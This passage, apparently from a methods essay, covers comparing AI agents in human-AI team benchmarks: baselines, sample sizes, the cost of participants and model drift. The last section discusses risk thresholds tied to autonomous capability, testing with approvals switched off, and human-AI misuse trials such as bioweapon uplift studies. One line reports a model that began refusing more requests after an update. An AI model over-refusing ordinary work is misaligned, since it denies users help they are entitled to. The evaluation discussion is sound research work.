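Repeated rounds also make it more likely that an agent passes by luck. Suppose help makes no difference, and the agent has a 65% chance of success on each of 100 tasks in every round. With T at 70%, it has about a 17% chance of passing any one round, but about a 61% chance of passing at least one of five. The tester would then conclude that the agent needed the kind of help it got in the round it passed.

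The level also depends on who helps the agent. An expert might get an agent to T with a few comments, while a beginner has to take over the work. If the user can do the tasks unaided, almost any agent will reach T once the user does most of the work.

Finally, the procedure partly mixes up an agent's ability with its design, which Feng and colleagues want to separate. An agent designed to work alone gets a lower autonomy level if it needs more help to reach T. That level is still useful to know, but for comparing A and B, the most useful part of the proposal is the detailed record of what kind of help each system received.

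### Six requirements

Each requirement below answers a way in which existing tests have gone wrong.

1. Every system can ask questions, request approval and hand over unfinished work, and somebody responds. The autonomous agent gets equal access to a person, who can check and repair its finished results.
2. The same people help every system, with the same limit on their time. Unequal help was part of the reason why the gap between the two models narrowed in CowPilot.
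3. The study includes a person alone, each system alone, each system with a person, and a person with a system that does nothing. With two systems, this makes six arms, or groups of runs under the same conditions.
4. The results show success at several amounts of human time, because the better system for a team with two minutes per task may not be the better one for a team with ten.
5. Every handover gets a finishing value. A person who hasn't seen the run finishes the task against the clock, and the runs by people alone supply the time for comparison.
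6. The designers choose tasks without looking at whether people or AI systems fail them. They could take a random sample of requests from a real work queue before testing any system, and keep the vague ones.

The last requirement rules out some easy options. The Stanford lab suggests opening existing benchmarks to people, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest interactive versions of benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. This saves effort, but a benchmark that has already lost its vague tasks will still lack them when people take part. Writing new tasks risks selecting only those where collaboration helps. Luo and colleagues define a suitable task for CentaurEval as one where AI almost always fails alone and a person with AI beats a person without it by a set margin. Such tasks can show how large the benefit is under favourable conditions, but not whether working together usually helps.

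### A system that does nothing

τ-bench's airline tasks show why a benchmark should include a system that does nothing. The empty agent that Zhu and colleagues tested beat one based on GPT-4o, because the grader counted doing nothing as a correct refusal.

A reader who didn't see the empty agent's 38% could easily take the GPT-4o agent's 35% as a sign of moderate skill. The problem is smaller in τ-bench's retail tasks, only 6% of which are impossible in this way. WebArena had a similar fault, because the language model that graded tasks with no valid answer accepted an empty reply.

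Such faults matter especially in a benchmark that gives credit for stopping. A system that reads the rules and refuses the change should pass, but the grader has to distinguish it from one that never started. Running the do-nothing system without a person shows how many points the grader awards for no work.

A fair benchmark would pair a person with an empty system to measure how much of a team score comes from the person. The empty system hands each task straight back, and the person does the work. Any success beyond what the empty system gets alone is then due to the person.

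*CowPilot* accidentally came close to including an arm in which people worked with a do-nothing system, because Llama 3.1 8B solved almost nothing alone and most of the team's success came from the people. People's work can raise other measures too. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), 99 people worked with an agent in 150 sessions, and every session delivered a result because the participants made sure the task got finished. The delivery rate might also have been 100% with a do-nothing system.

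This gives an answer to the objection that team scores reward the person's skill. For the same people and the same amount of time:

System's contribution = score of the person with the system − score of the person with the do-nothing system

The arm with people working alone is still necessary, because they don't have to open an interface, wait for a reply or read a message. If they do better than people with the do-nothing system, the difference shows how much worse people do just because they have to deal with an AI system.

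A do-nothing system is less convincing than a placebo pill because people will notice when it leaves a task undone. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how much AI helps people. The experts said it was often impossible to hide from participants whether they were using AI, so participants' expectations could affect the results. Researchers can at least hide from graders which arm a result came from, and avoid telling participants in advance which system is supposed to be better.

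### Success against human minutes

The table below adds a do-nothing system to the 100-task example. It assumes that a person takes 50 minutes to do a task from scratch and that people can eventually redo anything the systems got wrong. It leaves out the time people spend reading empty handovers.

| Human minutes for all 100 tasks | Do-nothing system | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 35 |
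| 450 | 9 | 70 | 71 |
| 1,350 | 27 | 90 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 5,000 minutes, people can do every task themselves, so all three systems get a perfect score. A benchmark with a generous time limit could therefore make a useless system look as good as a useful one. With 450 minutes, A and B both score more than 60 points higher than the do-nothing system.

If the lines between these points are straight, A leads B until people have spent about 430 minutes. With two minutes of help per task, or 200 minutes in total, A's lead is still about 13 points. After 430 minutes, the two stay within about a point of each other. Someone who compared them only at 450 minutes would pick B and miss how much the choice depends on the team's time.

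Managers can also start from the result they need and compare how much time people must spend to get it with each system. To get 70 correct results, people need 450 minutes with A and about 440 with B. Assisted evaluation addresses the same question, but measuring the answer in minutes distinguishes between systems at the same level of autonomy.

Researchers can estimate performance at many time limits from one session by saving the work every few minutes and grading each copy afterwards. This may understate performance under short limits, because people who have 30 minutes won't work as if they had only ten. A few sessions with a real ten-minute limit would show how much that matters.

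*Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) presents a curve of this general kind, plotting results against the effort of a simulated analyst who could intervene up to 30 times. The curve has a visible bend, which shows how much effort the team needed. The paper does not claim that collaboration helps people, since a simulator can't establish that. A count of interventions would also be a poor measure of effort for real people, who may spend several minutes reading before they decide not to intervene.

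The same simulation shows that a scoring rule can easily decide the winner. When the researchers raised the weight of readability and scale in the quality score from 0.40 to 0.60, collaboration came out ahead. They had fixed the threshold for success in advance, using pilot runs they excluded from the results. A fair benchmark should also fix its weights before anyone sees how A and B perform.

### How many runs a comparison needs

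Suppose people succeed on 60% of tasks with A and 70% with B. Researchers would usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (80% power) and at most a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. Each arm then needs this many runs:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.10² ≈ 356

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.65 is the average of the two success rates. At 30 minutes each, 356 runs take 178 hours of human time per arm. The earlier estimate's 190 or so conversations per system would be enough only if the measured difference reached the full 10 points. In about half of all studies, a real 10-point difference measures smaller than that, so a study of that size would often fail to detect it.

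Small differences are much more expensive to detect. To tell 60% from 65%, each arm would need about 1,470 runs, or 735 hours.

The figure of 356 also assumes that every run involves a different person. In practice, each participant would do several tasks, and a skilled participant would tend to succeed at many of them, so eight runs by one person give less information than eight runs by eight people. The usual correction is to multiply the number of runs by:

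1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With eight runs per person and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. Each arm then needs about 605 runs, or 303 hours.

#### Letting each person use both systems

A within-person design reduces these numbers by having every participant work with both systems. A participant's general skill then affects both systems' scores equally and mostly cancels out when researchers compare them.

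Suppose each person does tasks in pairs of similar difficulty, one with A and one with B. A pair helps to tell the systems apart only if one run succeeds and the other fails. If s is the share of pairs with such a split result, the number of pairs needed is:

Pairs = [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − 0.10²)]² / 0.10²

If the two results in a pair were unrelated, 46% of pairs would split, meaning the person succeeds with only one system. The study would then need about 359 pairs, and pairing would save nothing. But skilled people tend to succeed with both systems, and so do people given easy tasks, so fewer pairs should split. If people succeed only with B in 20% of pairs and only with A in 10%, then 30% of pairs split and the study needs 233 pairs.

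| Design | Runs with A and B together | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| A different person for every run | 712 | 356 |
| Separate groups for A and B, eight runs per person | About 1,210 | About 605 |
| Each person uses both systems | 466 | 233 |

If each participant did eight tasks, or four hours of work, the within-person study would need 59 participants. It might need more if people differ a lot in which system suits them, because pairs from the same person would still resemble each other.

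People can't do the same task twice, since they would remember it, so one participant does a given task with A and another does it with B. The order has to vary too, or the system that comes second will benefit from practice. CentaurEval's balanced design dealt with both problems, and Luo and colleagues also split the work into two sessions 24 hours apart to reduce fatigue. Habits can also carry over from one system to the next. Someone who has just used a system that flags its own problems might check the next system's results less carefully.

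#### The cost of the whole study

The other arms can be smaller because researchers only need them to detect larger differences. With 60 runs by people alone and 60 by people with the do-nothing system, researchers could reliably detect a gap of about 20 points between the do-nothing system and either A or B. If using the interface made people do worse, researchers could detect the drop only if it were larger than that. These 120 runs add 60 hours of human time, for a total of 293. The runs with each system alone add none.

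Paying participants $60 an hour would cost about $17,600, not counting recruitment, grading and the researchers' own work. Running all of τ²-bench's customer-service tasks with a simulated customer cost roughly $40. But the larger amount still seems affordable for a company about to introduce one of these systems to thousands of employees.

Studies of this size already take place. Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts who had worked on 16 studies. The median study had 110 participants, and three had more than 1,000. In 2026, researchers published a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. These studies mostly compared people with and without AI, so they show that the method is practical, but they don't show that anyone has used it to compare A with B.

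Kulveit and colleagues propose shared platforms and crowdsourced participants to cut costs further, citing LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, as a precedent. Crowdsourcing should work for tasks that most people can do, such as changing a booking. It is less suitable for repairs to SymPy, where a useful helper has to know the project. One expert in the interviews wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers were too expensive, and the results may not apply to lawyers.

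### People and models that change

Human participants make results harder to reproduce. Within-person designs control for differences in general skill, but people also differ in how well they use AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider this difference an especially important confounder and want researchers to start by finding a way to measure it. The interviewed experts suggested giving all participants basic training, testing their AI skills beforehand, and spreading experienced users evenly across the groups.

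Training everyone to the same level makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic if ordinary users get no training. Reporting results separately for beginners and experienced users would be better, because the systems could rank differently for each group. A beginner might need B's questions to notice what is missing from a request, while an experienced user would have included it from the start. Participants' expertise in the task also matters, because if they can do nearly every task alone, success rates will barely differ between systems and only the time saved will distinguish them.

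Models also change faster than researchers can finish studies with people, and a system can even change during a study. One expert described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers can ask the provider for a fixed version. If they can't get one, they should test A and B during the same weeks, so that one isn't tested entirely before an update and the other entirely after it.

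Another expert pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun a study with people when a newer model comes out. This is a disadvantage, but some arms of the study don't depend on the model. Researchers could reuse the results for people alone and for people with the do-nothing system, and add a single arm for the new model. In the design above, that arm would require 233 more runs, which would take about 117 hours.

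Old results become less reliable to reuse over time. Six months later, people may be better at using AI, and the ordinary software that the "people alone" group uses may have AI built in. Repeating a few runs with an older system would show whether scores have changed. If the older system scores five points higher with no change to the model, the newer system's score has probably benefited somewhat too.

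Companies could avoid much of the recruitment by using their own product launches. One expert noted that firms often release new technology in stages, which creates groups with and without it at little extra cost. A company could give some teams a version that asks for approval and others a version that doesn't, with the same model in both. This would compare the two designs on real work, but the company would still have to measure the quality of that work.

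### When nobody is meant to help

Autonomous tests are still needed to measure what a system could do unsupervised. If an AI system acts outside its operators' control, nobody will answer its questions or repair its mistakes, so a score that includes such help would overstate what it can do. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about self-driving cars, which need thorough testing on their own even though they will share the road with human drivers and may have people monitoring the fleet.

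However, a bounded system's autonomous score can understate its risk. Feng and colleagues observed in 2025 that safety frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as risk thresholds. They describe one agent that can earn money alone and another that fails to do so only because it needs a user's approval. If the user can give that approval with a click, the two agents pose similar risks.

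A test for this kind of risk should therefore approve every action automatically, or remove the limits altogether. These settings help show what the underlying model could do if somebody disabled the limits or stopped reading the approval requests, though they would be wrong for comparing products.

Misuse is also a different case, because the attacker is a person who can help the system. Kulveit and colleagues treat tests of whether AI could help someone design a biological weapon as evaluations of a human–AI team, and warn that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse.

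These studies have limits that matter for safety decisions. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals whose motives and skills differ. They can test only a few routes to harm, and finding no benefit from AI on one route doesn't rule out a benefit on another. One expert distinguished between how well people can use a model for a task now and how well they might use it after a few years of practice. Trials measure current use, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how well people might use it later.
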